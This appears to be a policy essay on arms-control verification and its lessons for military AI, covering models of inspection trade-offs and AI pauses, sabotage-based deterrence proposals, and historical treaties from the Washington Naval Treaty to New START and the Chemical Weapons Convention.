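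With δ at 0.95, an income of 1 per period is worth 20 in total. Suppose, consistent with the earlier example, that a conflict without inspections would give A 11 and B 8, destroying 1, and that the weapon would raise B's payoff to 14. If B expelled the inspectors and began to arm, it would have a one-in-ten chance of getting 14 and would otherwise get 8, for an expected payoff of 8.39 after the cost of investing. The deal must give B at least that much, so A can have at most 11.61. If access to B's bases makes an attack worth more than 11.61 to A, no division of the income will stop A from attacking.

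Suppose also that A's detection chance is 0.1 without inspectors. If each additional 0.1 shifts 0.1 of the conflict payoff from B to A, any detection chance between 0.35 and 0.71 supports a deal. If each additional 0.1 shifts 0.3 of the payoff, A needs a detection chance of at least 0.43 to deter B but prefers to attack once it exceeds 0.30. No level of inspector access then supports a deal, even though both states would be better off with one.

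How much inspectors reveal depends on the weapon and on the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into bombs. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly, while the bombs could be assembled quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would need to see far more to verify the second ban with equal confidence. A country with a free press and civilian-owned factories also has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the factories and helps keep the government in power.

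Military AI probably has a severe trade-off on both counts. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that verification would require access to a state's military and economic secrets, because military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI and is deeply integrated. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisably different, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Inspectors could then look for the military version without examining everything else.

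### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman argue that both countries would have done better with a deal in which Iraq proved it had disarmed and the United States left it alone.

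The United States could not have verified such a deal from outside. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Inspectors would have needed access to Saddam's many palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose task was to conceal the weapons programmes.

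But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the Special Security Office also protected him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

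Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence that a state is cheating. The appendix to their paper shows that without a deal, B stays closed even though A already knows that B will arm. B's intentions are no secret, so it stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

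The recordings and the pattern of obstruction support this account of Iraq's motives better than they support the older theory that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Later research found no evidence for that theory. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is harder to establish, because Iraqi leaders had also come to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. However good the monitoring is, a reward cannot persuade B to comply if B does not expect to receive it.

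Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the failed attempts to limit air and land forces between the world wars and in Cold War negotiations, and they suggest some ways to ease it. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, though the CIA's infiltration of UNSCOM shows why a state might not trust one. Better satellites and sensors can make inspectors unnecessary. Limited access may also be enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, Iran might have refused any deal that closed what critics called a loophole, since visits to the bases would have helped the United States choose targets.

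### How a response window can shrink

Monitoring that is good enough when an agreement begins may not stay good enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Both stop research that would make their systems more capable but continue safety research. But their stock of chips and data centres keeps growing, with computing power doubling every six months.

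At the start of the pause, one country is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed research at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lag because the follower had been getting 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to borrow as the gap closes. A secret programme started after a year of pause would have more computing power and would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7 months. The leader would see the same gap in capability throughout those two years, but its time to respond would shrink by more than half.

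Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the rival detects a breakout in time, it restarts its own research and both get 1. With a chance q of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, so q must be at least 0.32 to deter it. (The match with the figure in the earlier example is a coincidence.)

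Monitoring produces evidence of a breakout at an average rate of m findings per month, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to be at least 0.32, m must be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, which reduces each country's payoff by 27m. At the start, with a window of 12 months, the reduction is 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each country gains from a joint pause instead of a race. After two years it is 1.8, and both countries would rather race than accept it. The reduction equals the gain when the window is 6.89 months, in month 18.9.

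| Version of the example | Catch-up time the agreement needs (months) | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 5.44 | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | (never starts) |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | month 10.9 |
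| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | (never starts) |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so worth more to both countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold even at the start, because it would require a catch-up time longer than the 12 months available. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Close rivals may therefore be unable to begin an agreement that unequal rivals could keep for more than a year.

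Detection deters a breakout only if the government that finds it is also willing to respond. In the scenario from which Gan takes many of the inputs, a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan puts risks of that size into the game, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower, as a player of chicken would, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to respond to be credible only after about six months of safety research. Cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, a mutual race is still a possible outcome of the game.

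These dates depend on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. Gan describes the results as conditional boundaries, not estimated treaty lifetimes. The game also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the same example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to develop systems better than human experts in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by breaking out.

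The cost of monitoring in Gan's game includes only resources, not the security risk of transparency. This omission would matter more as the window shrank. If the two countries increase monitoring by sending inspectors to more places, they also expose more of what Coe and Vaynman's states wanted to hide. The agreement could then fail earlier than the table suggests, even if the inspections were cheap.

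Gan models a pause in AI development, so the number of months cannot carry over to a limit on weapons, but the mechanism might. A ban on fielding autonomous drones would not stop drone factories from expanding or commercial navigation software from improving. A state could therefore probably field a large force faster if it broke the ban in the ban's third year rather than the first, even if neither side's arsenal had visibly changed in the meantime. For long pauses, Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart, and negotiators could write similar terms into a limit on weapons.

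### Preventive action and deterrence by sabotage

When no deal is possible, A must either tolerate B's arming or act before B has the weapon. In the numerical example, A acts. B's attempts to arm would use up an average of 1.38 of the original 20, leaving 18.62 for the two states to share in peace. A conflict would leave them 19, so A cannot make a peaceful offer that is at least as good as fighting for both. A's action could be war, sabotage, sanctions or counter-arming, which is pre-emptive deployment if done before B's weapon is ready. Coe and Vaynman treat these four options as strategically equivalent, so their model cannot predict which one a government would choose.

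The best-known proposal for preventive action in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power would let a rival build a system able to dominate it, and propose to turn this into a stable form of deterrence. The threats would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres. A state that expected to lose its project to such attacks would have less reason to start it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for the sabotage, including the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

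The main objection is that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to capability, which also depends on algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A government might therefore miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack by mistake when a rival stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service. If each side knows that the other could attack by mistake, each has a reason to strike first.

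Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would push states towards inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish rivals for crossing a line if it needs inspections to see whether they have crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger does not begin with MAIM, but their answer does not give governments the information they would need to carry out the threat accurately.

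Sabotage may also do too little harm to deter. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state whose project is destroyed ends up about where it would have been had it stopped voluntarily. It therefore has little to lose by trying, particularly if sabotage only delays the work. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a determined state spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. If that protection worked, though, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

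Two of the RAND critics, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather make a sudden AI lead less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Either approach would reduce the advantage of acting first and would require less knowledge of a rival's progress than MAIM does.

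Threats of sabotage could make an inspection agreement harder to reach. Iraq resisted inspectors because a hostile power was looking for ways to use what they saw, and a government that expects attacks on its data centres has the same reason to keep inspectors out. The threats are also poorly suited to most military AI, because sabotage would rarely remove the capability. A project to build superintelligence may depend on a few enormous data centres, but drones can come from many factories and their software can be copied in minutes. A government that fears a rival's drones and cannot get an acceptable agreement is more likely to field its own early.

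## Past limits between rival powers on ships, missiles and warheads

Great powers have several times limited weapons that they feared in each other's hands. They agreed to limits on battleships in 1922, on nuclear tests in 1963, and on missiles and nuclear warheads from 1972 onwards. Historians can trace what each side was building beforehand, how it checked on the other and what it built next. They cannot know what the parties would have built without an agreement, but together these cases are better evidence than any model of how rivals behave under a limit.

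### Battleships between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and Japan planned eight of each. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped both programmes. It set the capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each and suspended nearly all construction of them for ten years.

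The treaty did not provide for inspections. As Coe and Vaynman explain, spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance, because capital ships were enormous, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear "from one source or another" about a new battleship. It accepted that spies might miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but thought such an excess hardly mattered. A navy that learned of a rival's new keel also had years to lay its own.

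Governments had different reasons for signing. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three: disarmament, stability and advantage. Disarmament aims to reduce arsenals and weaken the industries and habits of thought that sustain them. Stability aims to restrict weapons that favor an attacker while leaving those that help a defender. States seeking advantage want limits that preserve or improve their military position relative to a rival.

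The Washington treaty served three purposes. It pleased a large public movement for disarmament. It made an attack across the Pacific harder for either side by limiting fortified bases as well as battleships. It also gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, and gave Japan an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan strong in its own waters. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the US negotiators knew that Japan would accept that ratio.

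The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies soon began building cruisers up to that size. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on how to limit cruisers. In 1929 the US Congress authorised fifteen new ones, and by 1930 Japan had completed or started twelve heavy cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies, which the Washington treaty had not done.

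The London treaty was deeply unpopular in the Japanese navy, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed it. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw from the naval limits. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old maximum tonnage. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building battleships again but badly underestimated the size of the *Yamato* and its guns, so even with battleships, rivals could count the ships without knowing their full capabilities.

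Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with reducing spending on large warships for over a decade, and say the treaties ended because of political change in Japan and Germany. In their account, Japan left because its leaders no longer preferred mutual restraint to an arms race, not because monitoring failed, so better information about the American fleet would not have kept them in the treaty.

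The same powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies and agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and British officials worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Inspectors could probably have enforced that distinction, since Allied inspectors had done so in Germany after 1919 and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. But Britain would not admit inspectors. Its war stocks had fallen so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty feared inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Military drones resemble interwar aircraft more than battleships in this respect, because many of their parts and much of their software come from civilian industry.

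### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, with a series that included the largest explosion ever set off, and the United States soon followed. By early 1963 the two countries were negotiating a ban on all tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

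Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), neither side's proposed number of inspections came from a technical calculation. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept and how much opportunity for spying it should give the other side. American opponents of the test ban stressed that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but a cheat would have had to dig the cavity, contain the debris and hide the other signs of the work. Opponents assumed this would be easy, supporters assumed it would be hard, and the science of the time did not settle the matter.

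The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory. Both governments then moved their testing underground, where they carried out most of their nuclear tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the development of new warheads.

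Daley expects a similar dispute over limits on the computing power that states use to train AI, in which opponents would treat every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody could verify the agreement. Testing could also move out of sight again. If two states banned open-air trials of autonomous drones, which satellites can observe, their engineers would probably do more of the work in simulation.

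### Missile defences and missile launchers

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and the United States was considering one of its own. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier that Soviet defences would put pressure on the United States to add enough weapons to get through them, and that the Soviet Union would then do the same. Both countries, he wrote, would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". By this reasoning, a limit on defences would remove a reason to build offensive missiles.

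Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman argue that the next attempt, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), succeeded because reconnaissance satellites had improved enough for each side to count the other's missile silos. In 1972 the talks produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, which they later reduced to one. An interim five-year agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Neither agreement provided for on-site inspections, and both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

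Maurer's study of the American side shows that officials understood the same limit differently. The Secretary of State and the chief negotiator wanted to restrict missile defences because they thought them destabilising. The Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build, and at first wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase, two sites, only after the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then began to favour a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed ready to fund more, they pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. President Nixon eventually accepted equal limits because he thought the Soviet Union would agree to nothing else.

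Laird and Packard won terms that allowed continued research and some testing, while their allies on the National Security Council staff insisted on a right to withdraw. Officials who wanted an advantage saw the treaty as a pause during which American technology could mature. In December 2001 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would leave the treaty, although Russia was complying with it, and a wave of testing and deployment followed. Maurer sees the withdrawal as a natural result of the original compromise. This pattern gives a government that fears breakout reason to worry that a rival may sign a limit in order to race later on better terms.

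The effect on offensive weapons was disappointing at first. SALT I froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. In 1970 the United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Between 1972 and 1979 the number of American strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 to 9,200, and the Soviet number from roughly 2,500 to 5,000. One original argument for multiple warheads was that they could overwhelm missile defences, but the build-up continued after the ABM Treaty had greatly weakened that argument.

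Bargaining inside Washington added to the build-up. Perkovich notes that presidents have usually needed military leaders to endorse an arms agreement, and have secured their endorsement by funding weapons that the agreement does not cover. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". An agreement can therefore increase a government's spending on arms even if it calms that government's fears about its rival.

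Johnson's argument looks better over a longer period. By the 1980s, advocates of disarmament valued the ABM Treaty because when neither side could defend itself against missiles, both had less reason to fear reducing their own. The deepest reductions came while the treaty was in force. Russia's behaviour since the American withdrawal also fits Johnson's argument. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as answers to American missile defences. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists fear of those defences among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation, alongside prestige, parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Defences probably give a rival a reason to build more weapons, but limiting defences removes only one reason among several and may have little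 visible effect for years.

The United States and the Soviet Union also resolved a violation of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. American satellites spotted it during construction, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The radar took years to build, so the United States had plenty of time to find it and protest.

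### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. Perkovich says Reagan's officials made the offer partly to win support in Congress for new weapons. NATO responded to the SS-20 by deploying American missiles in Europe from 1983. The Soviet Union accepted Reagan's proposal in 1987, which Perkovich says came as a surprise. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

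Satellites could not verify this ban, because mobile launchers could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories, including those working on stealth technology, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The Central Intelligence Agency recommended no inspections.

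Coe and Vaynman describe how negotiators found a narrower arrangement. The United States asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. It knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Both governments now judged the transparency–security trade-off to be mild and signed the agreement.

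The SS-25 posed the hardest problem because it was a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. Both travelled in closed canisters. At missile bases, inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. The SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead, so inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister or learning much about the warhead's design. The method relied on a physical difference that both sides already understood. An external sensor could not detect a comparable difference between two drones that differ only in whether their software requires human approval for each strike.

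By the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Inspection made those numbers credible, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles. Maurer notes that some observers think the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was politically weak and wanted the domestic benefits of an agreement.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001 after thirteen years, as its terms provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Within weeks it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited. According to Kristensen and colleagues, debris from strikes in Ukraine confirmed in early 2026 that Russia had used the 9M729 there.

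American intelligence had found Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, but five years of accusations did not restore compliance. Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat because it thinks the balance has turned against it since it signed. The treaty bound only two countries and did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, while China was free to build unlimited ground-launched missiles. Russia may have decided that the limit no longer suited it. If so, renegotiating the treaty would have been more useful than adding inspections, which would only have proved the breach sooner.

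### Counting warheads under START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited strategic warheads, which SALT I had not done. It allowed each side up to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on up to 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides verified compliance with satellites, data exchanges and many kinds of on-site inspection. Perkovich says the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000, and that the United States and Russia have each had roughly 4,000 in recent years.

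*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) attributes this decline to a series of bilateral treaties, but that gives the treaties too much credit, because the Cold War ended at the same time. Governments also sometimes cut weapons that no agreement limits. In 1991 and 1992 both governments promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any verification. No treaty has ever limited such weapons, yet the US government's estimate of Russia's stock fell from 2,000–4,000 about fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000. In 2020 American commanders predicted a large increase, which Kristensen and colleagues say has not happened.

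The treaties had a clearer effect on planning. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped deployed and spare launchers together at 800, so that neither country could keep a large reserve for quickly exceeding the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries planned their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed these limits. This is fairly direct evidence that an agreement can shape what rivals expect of each other and what they build.

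Verification broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department later said that it could not determine whether Russia had complied in 2024. It was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this judgement came from satellites and other remote monitoring, known as national technical means. These could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

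### What happened when the limits expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said the idea sounded good, but his administration turned it down, and one official called the treaty a "bad deal". The main American objection was that the treaty left out a third country. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported.

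Both countries have warheads in storage that they could add to existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists and Kristensen et al. estimate how many warheads each country could add and how long it would take.

| Force | Possible additional warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | about 400 | up to several years |
| US submarines | 400–500 (realistically) | many months |
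| US bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 | several years |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | months |
| Russian bombers | hundreds | hours or days |

Both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals if they did everything possible, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely. Loading bombers would be the fastest option, but it would expose the weapons to accidents and terrorist attacks.

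There has been no visible surge so far. After the treaty expired, Russian officials said Russia would stay within its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In spring 2026, Kristensen and colleagues judged that Russia still appeared to be below those limits. They count about 1,796 deployed Russian warheads, including some 200 at bomber bases, most of which the treaty would not have counted. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February.

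Preparations for growth are easier to find. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, with work starting after March 2026. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on land-based missiles. In August 2026 Pentagon officials previewed a nuclear review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear war, which probably means more types of short-range weapon. They did not say whether the strategic force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm institute's yearbook, forecasts a rise in U.S. and Russian deployments.

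Each government has also become more suspicious of the other's plans. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington wanted a free hand and was ready to bring its stored warheads back into service, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Trump said that morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 American ones.

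The lack of a surge in the first ten months might mean that the treaty had restrained very little. Russia's conditional promise may also be providing some of the restraint that the treaty did, much as non-binding messages can support cooperation in a trust dilemma. A simpler explanation is that nuclear forces change slowly. Russia's new Sarmat missile, which it first planned to field in 2018, has repeatedly failed in tests, and the American modernisation programme is late and over budget. Ten months is too short to choose between these explanations, and without data exchanges, outside estimates will become less reliable every year. The lack of a surge is also poor evidence about military AI, which can change much faster.

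### Where the effort went

Limits between rivals lasted longest on large objects that took years to build and that the other side could count, such as battleships and missile silos. Where satellites were not enough, as with mobile missiles, the parties needed inspections that could confirm the count while revealing little else. Even then, an agreement depended on both governments continuing to want it. Japan no longer did by 1934, the United States by 2001, and Russia some time before 2014.

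When an agreement limited one kind of weapon, rival powers often shifted their effort to what it left unrestricted. The naval powers were probably still better off after shifting from battleships to heavy cruisers, which were less powerful and cost far less. Putting multiple warheads on each missile was a worse substitute, because one missile could then destroy several of the enemy's missiles in their silos, which increased the reward for striking first. The arsenals grew more dangerous even though the number of launchers stayed fixed. A limit on military AI would also need to be judged by whether the activity it led to was more or less dangerous than the activity it stopped.

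Negotiators eventually closed some of these gaps, but they took eight years to extend the naval limits to cruiser numbers and nineteen to get from SALT I to a treaty that reduced strategic warheads. AI software changes in months, so if a cap on drones excluded their software, a similar delay would leave most of the competition outside the agreement.

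## Past bans on gas, germ weapons, blinding lasers and landmines

The treaties on ships and missiles bound a few powers that could count each other's weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably be open to every state, and would forbid a whole kind of weapon instead of capping its numbers. Governments have banned poison gas, biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines in this way. Only the ban on possessing chemical weapons included serious inspections, so the other cases show how far states will rely on promises they cannot check.

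### Poison gas

Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically legal because its troops released the gas from canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, however it was released, along with bacteriological weapons, but let states keep making and storing both. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would stop binding them if others broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

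The main European powers all had poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other in battle. They may have obeyed the law, feared retaliation or doubted that gas was worth using. Law alone is a poor explanation, because Italy was a party to the Geneva Protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Germany murdered people with gas in its camps while keeping it off the battlefield.

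Fear of retaliation fits the record better. Italy used gas on Ethiopians, and Japan used it on Chinese troops, when neither could reply in kind. Some governments encouraged the fear. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said that his country still kept to the protocol but was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them first. Other Soviet leaders thought this a gross indiscretion because it revealed that they had such weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Germany had developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than older gases, but Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too. Germany might have been less restrained if it had known that the Allies had none.

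Gas was also of limited use between well-equipped armies. Soldiers with masks could survive it, the wind could blow it back, and the attackers would have had to fight in protective clothing. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them will not give them up. We cannot use the Ethiopian and Chinese cases to separate the effect of low military value from that of fear of retaliation, because most of the victims had neither masks nor gas of their own. Both probably mattered. Gas offered so little advantage against a prepared enemy that even a moderate fear of reprisals was enough to deter its use.

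The law still made restraint easier by giving both sides a simple rule against gas. Fear of reprisals also led Britain and Germany to try to spare each other's cities at the start of the war, but that restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz. A rule that allowed some bombing left room for error and suspicion, whereas any use of gas would have been an obvious breach.

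Autonomous weapons would be closer to the bombers in this respect. A drone that attacked without approval because of a software fault could look like a deliberate violation. Investigators can find traces of gas in soil or blood, but the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person chose its target. Autonomous weapons also have greater military value, since a drone that can finish an attack on its own is still useful after jamming cuts its link to the operator.

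The Geneva Protocol did little to slow deployment, as one would expect of a ban on use. Each side kept large stocks of gas so that it could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation helped keep gas off the battlefield.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, went much further. It bans developing, making and storing chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction and make routine visits to civilian chemical plants. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stock, completing the destruction of the more than 70,000 tonnes that member states had declared.

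Inspectors had more trouble with chemical weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine bombs in 2017. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Any party to the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

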